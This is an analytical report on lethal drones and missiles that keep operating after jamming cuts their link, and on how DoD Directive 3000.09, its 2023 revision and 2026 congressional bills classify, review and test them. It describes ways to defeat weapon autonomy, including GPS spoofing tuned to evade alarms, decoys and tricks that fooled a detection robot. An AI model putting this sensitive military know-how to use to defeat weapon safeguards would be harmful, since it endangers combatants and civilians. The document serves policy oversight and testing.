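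The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is strong, because it had no equipment for remote control, but the evidence about how it chose its target is weaker. A drone may carry the same computer just to navigate by terrain, so the claim about targeting depends on the code, and the public account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The Times photographed computers in two other drones, but its article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

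Even if the experts are right about everything, the strike is hard to place on the scale. If a person chose the gas station as the target and the software chose only where to hit it, the drone was continuing to a fixed place. If the drone could instead have attacked a nearby truck or person because its list included such targets, it was attacking described types of target in an area. The published code, or a list of what the drones hit elsewhere, would help show which it was.

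International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence, Russia's V2U drone uses an Nvidia computer to fly and select targets autonomously. Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew toward Russian positions without any communications link. He said, "Everything it sees will be killed." According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, operators later flew other drones over the site and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 calls his statements, which he made two years after the test, the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers.

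If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test also shows how little a human decision to attack can specify. Somebody chose the place and time, but "everything it sees" puts no limit on the type of target. The drones could not have spared a medic or a soldier with raised hands unless someone had trained them to.

Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Yet UNITED24 reports that the defense ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. The rules may be internal instructions with exceptions for tests, but the article doesn't explain the contradiction.

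Some newer products are difficult to classify from public descriptions. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026) says that AI helps Bumblebee drones pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and hit it, with or without a pilot and under jamming. That could mean that a pilot marks the target before the drone takes over, or that no pilot takes part at all. ZIR's developers were more explicit. They told CSIS that an operator can use ArduPilot to upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a specified zone, and that the drone can carry it out without communications. CSIS doesn't say that anyone has used the feature in combat.

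Meduza says that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets an operator has already chosen. Zhluktenko likewise said in August that all systems on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop, although he presumably knows the Ukrainian side best. By late 2026, weapons that select their own targets had therefore moved beyond the laboratory, but the public evidence shows only tests and scattered attacks.

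### Limits on time, area, target type and number of attacks

A weapon authorized to attack a type of target can have very wide or very narrow limits. These limits are design choices, and a proposal that mentions only "autonomous engagement" omits them, even though they are the most important part.

The time limit for acting without a link should start when a person last confirmed the target or the search area, not when the link failed. If a commander checked the area twenty minutes before the jamming began, the approval is already twenty minutes old when the link drops. Fuel or battery life is no substitute for this limit. A Harpy carries enough fuel to circle for up to nine hours, but the commander's information may be out of date by the ninth hour.

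An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* prefers that the operator guide a drone to the target area before it starts searching alone. He warns that if it flies 200 km by itself, an error on the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly troops. At the Hornet's cruising speed, that flight would take 1 hour 40 minutes to two hours. His proposal shortens the time without supervision but still lets the drone find its own target.

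A boundary on where the drone may search only works if the drone can determine its position, and the jamming that cut the link may also have blocked GPS. Suppose its backup navigation drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, so that after 30 km it could be 600 meters off. If the permitted area ends 300 meters from a village, the drone may be over the village while its software places it inside the boundary. The planners would have to move the boundary back by more than the likely error, or make the drone stop searching whenever it can't determine its position precisely enough.

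The search area should also match the search time. Limiting the weapon to a small box around an artillery position that a reconnaissance drone saw five minutes ago is close to having a human choose the target, but assigning it a long stretch of highway is not, even if the coordinates are exact.

**Target type.** ZIR's software can recognize infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defense systems, armored vehicles and tanks. Someone has to write a much shorter list of what it may attack. A tank is nearly always military, but a truck may belong to a farmer, and the label "infantry" doesn't distinguish soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Leaving civilian cars off the list protects them only if the software rarely mistakes a car for a permitted target.

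Restricting the types of target a drone may attack makes it less effective. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys, and soldiers often travel in ordinary vehicles, so a drone that may attack only tanks will miss real targets and sometimes hit an inflatable tank instead. Even so, soldiers' use of ordinary vehicles doesn't make every van a suitable target.

A limit on the number of attacks has to cover the whole launch. A single one-way drone has a useful built-in limit because it can attack only once, but a hundred of them can make a hundred attacks. If one identification in ten is wrong, on average ten of those attacks will be on the wrong target.

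A limit on the team's total number of attacks also has to hold when the drones lose contact with each other. If a team is allowed two attacks and jamming splits it in half, each half may still count both attacks as available, and the team may make four. The planners can prevent this by assigning one attack each to two particular drones before takeoff. But then no other drone can make the attack if one of those two is lost, which reduces the adaptability that was the reason for using a team.

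The risk to civilians depends on the combination of these limits. An hour's search for air defense radars in a small, empty area, with one attack allowed, could put fewer civilians at risk than a ten-minute search for trucks on a busy road. If a drone needs a pilot's approval while the link works but may attack anything on its list once the link drops, an enemy can change which rules apply by switching on a jammer. Planners should therefore grant the wider authority only over places where they would accept its use from the start.

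A weapon can also have several authorities that apply in sequence. An FPV drone might finish an attack if the pilot marked the target less than 90 seconds ago and the tracker hasn't lost it for more than five seconds. If either condition fails, the drone climbs and tries to reconnect for a minute, in case the extra height gets it clear of a hill or the jamming. If it can't reconnect, it disarms its warhead and lands in a field the pilot chose before takeoff.

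## Applying Directive 3000.09 to a weapon that may lose its link

Under Directive 3000.09, what a weapon may do after its link fails largely determines who in the Pentagon has to approve it. When the department rewrote the directive in 2023, it dropped the only sentence that dealt directly with lost communications.

### Which text is in force

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012. A 2017 edition changed only official titles and references. The current text took effect on January 25, 2023, and canceled the 2012 directive. The older editions are still online, so readers can easily quote a rule that no longer applies.

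In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The 90 days ended on September 3. As of December 4, 2026, there was no public sign of an update, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The department could have finished a new version without publishing it. Anyone applying the directive should first check the date of the copy on the department's website. The memorandum refers to the "Secretary of War" because the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

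The memorandum gives only general guidance on the new content, and parts of that guidance are in tension. It aims to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests a looser directive. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon while its link is down, so a strict reading would allow few weapons that pick their own targets under jamming. Officials could reply that they can take corrective action before launch or between missions.

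In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to trigger incidents.

### The sentence about lost communications

The 2012 sentence, which the Department of Defense kept unchanged in 2017, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon did not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected.

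If the link failed after a pilot had marked a truck, the clause let the drone finish its attack on that truck. If the truck disappeared into a tunnel, the drone could not switch to the next one on the road. The clause covered degraded links as well as lost ones, so it still applied when an occasional message got through.

The Department of Defense left this sentence out of the 2023 text and did not move it to another paragraph or to the glossary. Three other provisions now do most of its work:

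- A semi-autonomous weapon is still one that is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone designed to pick new targets when jammed doesn't meet that definition.
- Semi-autonomous weapons avoid senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons.
- Weapons with both kinds of mode need senior approval unless another exemption covers them.

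A drone that selects its own targets only when jammed has an autonomous mode, even if a pilot flies it on 99 missions out of 100.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads the language on modes the same way. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and annotated the new one for the Washington think tank CNAS. His examples are the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, air defense systems whose crews can choose among several levels of autonomy. He annotated only the changes he thought most significant, and the missing sentence isn't among them.

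The department gives no reason in the 2023 text for removing the clause. The drafters probably thought it redundant once they had written the rule on modes. But the two versions differ slightly, because the old clause covered what the weapon did and the new provisions depend on what its makers intend. If a jammed drone's tracker slipped from the marked truck to a bus, a reviewer in 2012 could have said that the design broke a specific rule. Under the 2023 text, the attack on the bus is an unintended engagement, and the department has to reduce the chance of such failures to "acceptable levels". The old rule was also easier to apply, because a program manager could read it in one sentence instead of deriving it from definitions.

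Neither version of the directive bans weapons that select targets on their own when jammed. The 2012 clause limited only semi-autonomous weapons, and a weapon that fell outside it went to senior officials, who could approve it. The clause is therefore not proof that the United States once prohibited such weapons.

### Ending an attack when there is nobody to ask

Another rule in the 2023 text that bears on jamming covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon should complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

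Losing the link does not trigger this duty by itself. Suppose a commander allows an approved autonomous drone to search a box 2 km on each side for twenty minutes, and jamming cuts the link after five. The drone can still stay within both limits, so it may search for the remaining fifteen minutes. It then has to stop, because the operator can't extend the time without a link. If the drone also loses GPS at the eighth minute and can no longer detect whether it is inside the box, it should stop then, because it might break the area limit.

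A commander could order the weapon to attack only while it is connected, so that losing the link would end the attack. The directive allows this limit but doesn't require it.

The directive also sets no maximum for the time and area limits. An order to search 200 km of highway for three hours would be bounded in both but would hardly confine the weapon. Scharre points out that the 2012 text required only a time limit, and that with the added area limit the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". This is a real improvement, even though the area can still be very large. He also notes that the testing and training behind these rules once had to "ensure" that weapons complied and now has to "provide sufficient confidence", a weaker requirement.

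The directive also does not define what ending an engagement means for a weapon in flight. A drone that is still searching can climb away, land or disarm its warhead, but a missile two seconds from impact may have no safe place to divert to. Every design has a last moment at which the weapon can still break off, and a commander relying on this rule needs to know when that is.

### Whether a supervised weapon stays supervised

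An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system must be designed to let an operator intervene, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The directive's glossary lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. Together, these passages mean that the operator should still be able to intervene when jamming has disrupted the weapon.

A manufacturer might reply that the definition is about design, and that an enemy's jammer doesn't change the design of a weapon built to let an operator intervene. That argument is reasonable when losing the link is a rare fault, but unconvincing when the department buys the weapon because it expects the link to fail. The designers then know that nobody will be able to intervene in the conditions the weapon is meant for.

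Such a weapon can stay within the definition if it has a second means of control that jamming can't affect, such as a switch beside the gun or a cable, or if it stops when it loses contact. A weapon that checks the link every second, stops after three missed checks, and needs ten seconds between engagements can start at most one engagement after the link fails. If it instead kept firing for ten minutes without supervision, it could start 60.

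A weapon that stops when it loses its link is less useful under jamming. For a gun protecting a base from missiles, stopping could be fatal. In that case, the honest course is to classify the weapon as autonomous without supervision and seek approval on that basis.

### How the directive classifies each authority

The table applies the 2023 definitions to the scale of lost-link authorities and adds two rows for cases the directive treats separately. It assumes that the weapon is armed and that a person selects its targets while the link works, except in the row on supervised weapons.

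| Lost-link authority | Class | Senior review | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or abort | Semi-autonomous | No | None |
| Loiter and try to reconnect | Semi-autonomous | No | A drone that may attack while it waits |
| Continue to a fixed place | Semi-autonomous | No | Software that chooses which object at the place to hit |
| Finish an attack on a marked target | Semi-autonomous | No | A tracker that loses the target and finds a similar one |
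| Attack members of a group that a person selected | Semi-autonomous if the group is specific | No, if the group is specific | **A group that has scattered since anyone saw it** |
| Continue supervised defense without a supervisor | Autonomous; "operator-supervised" is doubtful | Depends on whether the exemption survives | **Whether loss of the link changes the class** |
| Attack a described type of target | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt | A type so rare that only one example is in the area |
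| Reassign targets within a team | Semi-autonomous if a person selected every target | No, if a person selected every target | A team that treats a new arrival as part of the old group |
| Choose new targets within a team | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt | Commander's permission given in advance for a whole category |

The two rows on teams separate functions that DARPA combined in CODE. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets software prioritize selected targets, so a team that divides six marked launchers among its aircraft can remain semi-autonomous. If a seventh launcher appears and the team attacks it without specific approval, the machine has selected a target, even if the team had permission in advance to attack "any launcher".

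### Specific target groups and other hard cases

Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. The 2012 directive used the term without defining it, which he says caused considerable confusion. The new definition covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) tests the definition with a difficult case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article describes it as uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Such a search would arguably break the connection to the commander's original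 judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if it led to an unlawful attack.

The tanks approved as targets could move a long way before the swarm takes off. In twenty minutes at 20 km/h, each tank could travel up to 6.7 km from where the reconnaissance aircraft saw it, so it could be anywhere in an area of 140 km². That area keeps growing during the swarm's flight, and other enemy tanks or friendly ones might also be in it.

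The best way to resolve the case is to ask how the swarm identifies a tank as part of the formation. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank since the group broke up, the swarm is still attacking the particular tanks that the commander chose. If the swarm has only the model of tank and the last known position, it is searching an area for a type of target, which the directive's definition excludes. Just Security notes that the examples in the definition all use the word "particular", which supports this reading. But the directive doesn't specify how closely connected the members of a group must be, or whether a group can lose its status after launch.

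Missiles that lock on after launch raise a similar problem. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator selected. It gives no minimum probability. If similar vehicles are spread at random, the chance that none of them is in the search area is

P = e⁻ⁿ

where n is the average number of such vehicles in an area of that size. In the earlier example, a truck moved at 40 km/h and there was one similar truck for every 5 km². If the seeker has to search everywhere the truck could have gone, the chance that it finds no other truck is over 99 percent after five seconds, about 55 percent after 86 seconds, and practically zero after ten minutes. A crew could follow the best available procedure in all three cases, but only the first would give much assurance that the missile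 hits the selected truck.

A missing data link doesn't prove that a weapon selected its own target, because a fire-and-forget missile also works without one. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces. According to Just Security, there was no data connection between the operator and the munition, and some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. An investigator would need to know what the operator had selected before launch and whether the software could choose something else.

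According to Just Security, Ukrainian operators in Operation Spiderweb selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, while the drones could adjust their routes after losing the signal, prioritize targets and detonate on their own. If that is accurate, the operation fits the directive's semi-autonomous definition because operators selected the target groups. Ukraine's statement that the warheads activated automatically when they detected targets makes that classification less certain.

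Some weapons have abilities that their owners have chosen not to use. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole attack by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to function autonomously. An autonomous mode that the manufacturer has locked might not count as intended, but it plainly does if it unlocks automatically when jamming begins.

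### Senior review and its exemptions

Suppose a military service wants a drone to hunt mobile air defense radars. A pilot flies it over a satellite link and approves each attack. If the link drops, the drone is allowed to attack any radar of a listed model within a marked area for up to an hour.

The service first has to check whether the directive applies. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire. An unarmed scout drone is outside the directive, however autonomous it is, and a fiber-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact may be too. The radar hunter is armed and can guide itself, so the directive applies.

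The service then looks at four exemptions from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks that are sudden or massed. They may select only equipment as targets, never people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment.
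4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The radar-hunting drone fits none of these exemptions. Its lost-link mode rules out the first, and the second and third cover only defense. The fourth might apply if the drone jammed radars instead of destroying them.

Arguments about jamming usually pay too little attention to the two defensive exemptions. In 2012, the directive exempted defensive weapons only if they protected crewed bases or platforms. Scharre explains that this kept people near the weapon and in physical control of it, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network, or on an uncrewed vehicle. Scharre also notes that the third exemption is not limited to local defense against sudden or massed attacks. Zachary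 Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that these changes made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The data link may be the supervisor's only means of controlling such a weapon. The department has thus exempted some weapons from senior review on the condition that a person supervises them, even though jamming can cut off that person's contact with the weapon. On the stricter reading of "operator-supervised", such a weapon qualifies for the exemption only if it stops firing when it loses contact or if the supervisor has another way to control it. The directive should state this requirement explicitly.

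The service that develops a weapon makes the first decision about its class. Since 2023, the department's purchasing rules must require a service to record in writing any decision that an exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. According to Scharre, services did not have to do this before. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks.

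Without an exemption, the radar hunter goes through two reviews. The first comes before formal development, which for most programs begins after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to approve. They check, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
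- the weapon respects its limits in time and area, or stops or asks for input;
- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to things that are not targets;
- the service has a plan for realistic tests, including against enemy action;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer. The officials now look for demonstrated results. They must also confirm that operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

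Jamming makes some of these checks hard to apply. An operator can follow a clear deactivation procedure and still fail to stop the weapon because the signal doesn't arrive. The directive also requires AI weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If the radar-hunting drone were jammed, only the drone itself could do this. The reviewers would have to decide whether an automatic stop is enough, given that the software that has to detect the mistake may be the same software that caused it.

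Approval covers a particular weapon in a particular use. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside what officials approved. An approval given for occasional jamming might not cover a war in which jamming is constant. Combatant commanders must also make sure that nobody modifies or uses a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without approval. This matters for drones with open autopilot software, because a unit can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one in minutes by uploading a mission to find and destroy targets in a zone.

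The directive defines fielding as operational use and excludes testing and exercises, so DARPA's flights at Yuma, which used simulated targets, would not have counted as fielding. A successful demonstration comes before the approval decision and does not show whether officials would approve the weapon.

### Waivers and what the public can see

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", a provision Scharre calls an escape clause from the approval process. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together. The 2023 text replaced "and" with "or", which Scharre reads as allowing any one of them to make the request.

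Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and a waiver doesn't cover that part. It also doesn't cover the general policy that a weapon must stay within its limits or else stop or request input. The radar hunter must therefore still meet these rules under a waiver, but without senior officials checking that it does.

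A service would ask for a waiver during a war with heavy jamming, because jamming that grounds its drones creates an urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogs AI legislation, lists text that would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Readers can check whether this requirement is in force by looking for section 130g in title 10 of the current US Code.

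The public knows very little about how the department uses these procedures. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Just Security infers from the directive that the military doesn't currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It says that no reports contradict this, but that the department has never stated it directly. The directive allows officials to approve such a weapon without announcing it, which weakens the inference.

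When a company says that its drone "complies with Directive 3000.09", an outsider usually can't tell whether the drone passed both reviews or the service decided that it needed none. A better question is which exemption or approval the weapon relies on, and whether that covers its behavior without a link.

### Proposals in Congress

A directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The president's order to do so put Directive 3000.09 at the center of a debate in Washington, and several members of Congress tried to turn parts of it into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* called the directive a "relatively obscure Pentagon policy document."

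The most important proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense policy bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee finished the draft on June 10 and largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to let human operators supervise them, include methods of intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, supply enough monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

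These requirements are hard to apply to a weapon without a link, because nobody can supervise it, stop it or take manual control. If the law required these abilities at every moment, it would prohibit attacks by the radar hunter under jamming, and arguably even the last seconds of an ordinary terminal-guidance attack. If it required them only while the link worked, it would change little for jammed weapons. The second reading fits the committee's purpose better, since Liang reports that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. But courts and Pentagon lawyers shouldn't have to guess which reading applies, and one added sentence could specify which functions must stop when supervision becomes impossible.

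The House committee's version, approved on June 5, asks the department to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but it is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own bills, as did Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. The Senate committee adopted much of the Kelly-Subramanyam text. It did not adopt Gillibrand's ban, but its draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang attributes the surge in bills to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, which had already led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

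None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over total defense spending and Iran. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the policy bill and defense spending at the same time.

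The midterm elections may help the Senate provisions even if this bill fails. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Democrats won both chambers and will take control of the committees on January 3, 2027. Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, could put the same language into the next bill, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

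### Competing calls to change the definitions

Just Security recommends that the department keep the directive's structure but tighten its terms, starting with a clearer limit on specific target groups. It also recommends explaining where newer uses of AI belong, such as software agents that propose and carry out several steps of a military plan. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose a larger change, which is to treat the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right and revise the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match.

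The case for the larger change is clearest for a drone that loses its link. Suppose software at a headquarters picks a truck from a video feed and sends its position and image to a drone, which then loses contact and attacks that truck. The drone only tracked a target it received before losing contact, so on its own it looks like a semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person chose the truck. If an officer had approved the truck as a target, the same drone with the same software would easily fit the semi-autonomous definition.

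Reviewers can reach the right answer under the present text by asking whether a person selected the target, wherever the software runs. But a service might review only the drone and overlook the software at headquarters. The CSIS proposal would make that omission harder, though it could also bring much ordinary planning software into a review process built for weapons. A narrower fix would be to state that a target assigned by software counts as selected by an operator only after a person has approved that particular target.

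Redefining the weapon system doesn't settle whether a dispersed tank formation is still one group, so the case of the scattered tanks needs a different fix. For weapons that may lose their links, Just Security's clarification is therefore the more urgent of the two. The department could add that a group is no longer specific once neither a person nor a sensor has kept track of its members, and it could restore the 2012 sentence on lost communications. These changes would give program offices a clear rule before October 2027, when the department plans to create the Autonomous Warfare Command (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026).

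## Testing the weapon without its link and recognizing failure

The officials who approve a weapon under Directive 3000.09 depend on its test results. Those results matter most for the weapon's behavior after its link drops, when nobody can correct a mistake. This behavior is also the hardest to test, because a drone that loses its link stops sending the video testers need to see what it is doing.

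### What the directive requires of tests

In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests of the whole weapon. The tests must show that the weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". An enemy who learns that a jammed drone attacks anything on its list may put a jammer beside a decoy, so a test against a passive enemy does not meet this standard. Testers must also look for emergent behavior, which nobody programmed and which arises from interactions between parts of a system. These rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it.

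The directive requires errors to be kept to "acceptable levels", not eliminated. It states that this doesn't mean never engaging targets, but it gives no number for "acceptable".

The rules on retesting refer to a weapon's operating state, which is roughly what it is doing at a given moment, such as flying under command, searching alone or returning home. A state transition matrix describes how the weapon can move from one state to another, and losing the link causes one such move. If a software update lets a drone that has lost its link start searching, when previously it could only return home, the matrix has changed and the whole weapon may need new operational tests.

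The Department of Defense's 2012 text required testing for every new or revised state of a weapon. The 2023 text requires this testing "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office. The amount of retesting a new lost-link mode gets therefore depends on how closely that office follows the weapon.

### Cutting the link while still watching the weapon

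Testers can cut the operator's link and still monitor the weapon over another frequency or with an onboard recorder. The weapon's software must have no access to either, or it may behave as if it were still connected. The weapon carries an inert warhead, and the software logs when a live one would have detonated.

A test range normally needs an independent way to stop a drone that heads for the boundary. Nobody will have that in war, so testers should count each use of it as a failure of the weapon. If they record those flights as aborted runs and leave them out of the results, the weapon will look better than it is.

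Cutting the link once, at a convenient moment, tests very little. Suppose the testers vary the moment of the cut (five options), the background (four), what fails (commands, video or both) and satellite navigation (working, jammed or false). That makes 180 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 20 flights can include every pair of conditions at least once, for example snow together with false navigation signals. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, includes this method, which engineers call combinatorial testing. It is good at exposing faults that need two conditions to occur together, but nearly useless for measuring how often a rare error happens, because some pairs occur only once.

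The manual also tells testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares nothing with the training data. Otherwise, software could score well because its developers had tuned it to recognize the test pictures. The test set has to include unfamiliar conditions and misleading inputs. Testers also have to consider how compressing a model to run on a different computer affects it, which matters for cheap guidance modules with little processing power.

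The manual will not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for it mature. It would therefore not cover a drone team that learned its tactics this way in simulation.

Two further Department of Defense guidebooks, both from 2025, cover testing during development. One calls for repeated evaluation as an autonomous system's abilities grow. The other, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, adds "calibrated trust" to the things to test, meaning that operators should rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. If a weapon may lose its link, operators need to know before launch how far to rely on it.

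### How these weapons fail

Under the directive's definition, jamming, spoofing, decoys or an unexpected situation can make a weapon fail while every component is in working order.

| Failure | Typical cause | Sign the onboard software might detect | Sign people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | Unfamiliar angle, weather or vehicle | A low confidence score, sometimes | Later pictures show the wrong kind of wreck |
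| Tracker jumps to another object | Smoke, trees, vehicles that cross paths | A sudden change in size, speed or direction | A hit some distance from the marked target |
| Decoy | Inflatable copies, false radar emissions | No heat or movement where a real target has both | More "kills" than the enemy had vehicles |
| False navigation signal | An enemy transmitter that imitates satellites | Satellite position disagrees with other sensors | Several drones miss in the same direction |
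| Outdated orders | People or troops moved after the link failed | Only the time since the last order | Staff know of the change but can't send it |
| One error spreads through a team | A shared label or shared software | Disagreement between teammates that looked separately | Several weapons hit the same wrong object |
| No means of recall | Jamming, or no working receiver | Missed link checks | No acknowledgment of an abort order |

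Onboard checks catch the obvious versions of these failures. A truck at 40 km/h moves about 0.4 meters between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. If the tracked object seems to jump 5 meters in one frame, it would have to be moving at 150 meters per second, so the software can reject the match. But when two similar trucks pass close together, the tracker can switch from one to the other without any jump.

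A patient enemy can hide a false navigation signal in the same way. If the signal shifts a drone's apparent position by half a meter per second, the drone is 300 meters off after ten minutes. At 100 km/h, it has flown nearly 17 km by then, and a backup navigation system that drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown may be wrong by about 330 meters. The gap between the two positions is no larger than it might be on a normal flight, so it gives no grounds for an alarm.

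Agreement within a team of drones can also be misleading. If three drones each misidentify a bus one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If they run the same software and see the bus from the same side, they may all be wrong nearly one time in ten. A test of a single drone can't show which of these numbers applies. Testers have to show the whole team a misleading object and count how many drones misidentify it.

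Having no means of recall multiplies the other failures. Suppose a unit launches a drone every two minutes and each one flies for 40 minutes without a link. By the time somebody discovers a fault that the drones share, about 20 of them are already in the air and can't be called back.

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British military's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators contacted their headquarters through a neighboring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

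The Patriot's crew sat beside their weapon and could have held fire, so the attack was not autonomous. But the incident shows that a poor link takes away information as well as control. Other units might have known that the object was friendly, and a drone cut off from its network also loses such warnings.

### Target recognition outside familiar conditions

Several American experiments show how recognition software can fail when conditions change. Defense One reported in 2021 on an Air Force program whose developers had given it images of a single missile from a slanting angle. When the Air Force tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said the software's confidence in its answers was still 90 percent. Programming a jammed drone to abort when its confidence is low would have done little to prevent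 these errors.

Weather can similarly reduce accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images, was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow.

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a DARPA test in which Marines played an enemy trying to beat a robot's detection software. Engineers spent six days training the robot to detect Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

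These results are two or more years old, and recognition software has very probably improved since then, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to how a 2026 weapon will perform. The Marines' tricks might fail against a newer detector. But they took only a day to find tricks that six days of ordinary testing had not revealed, which is a good reason to include in every test an opposing team that is free to improvise.

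### What 300 clean trials can show

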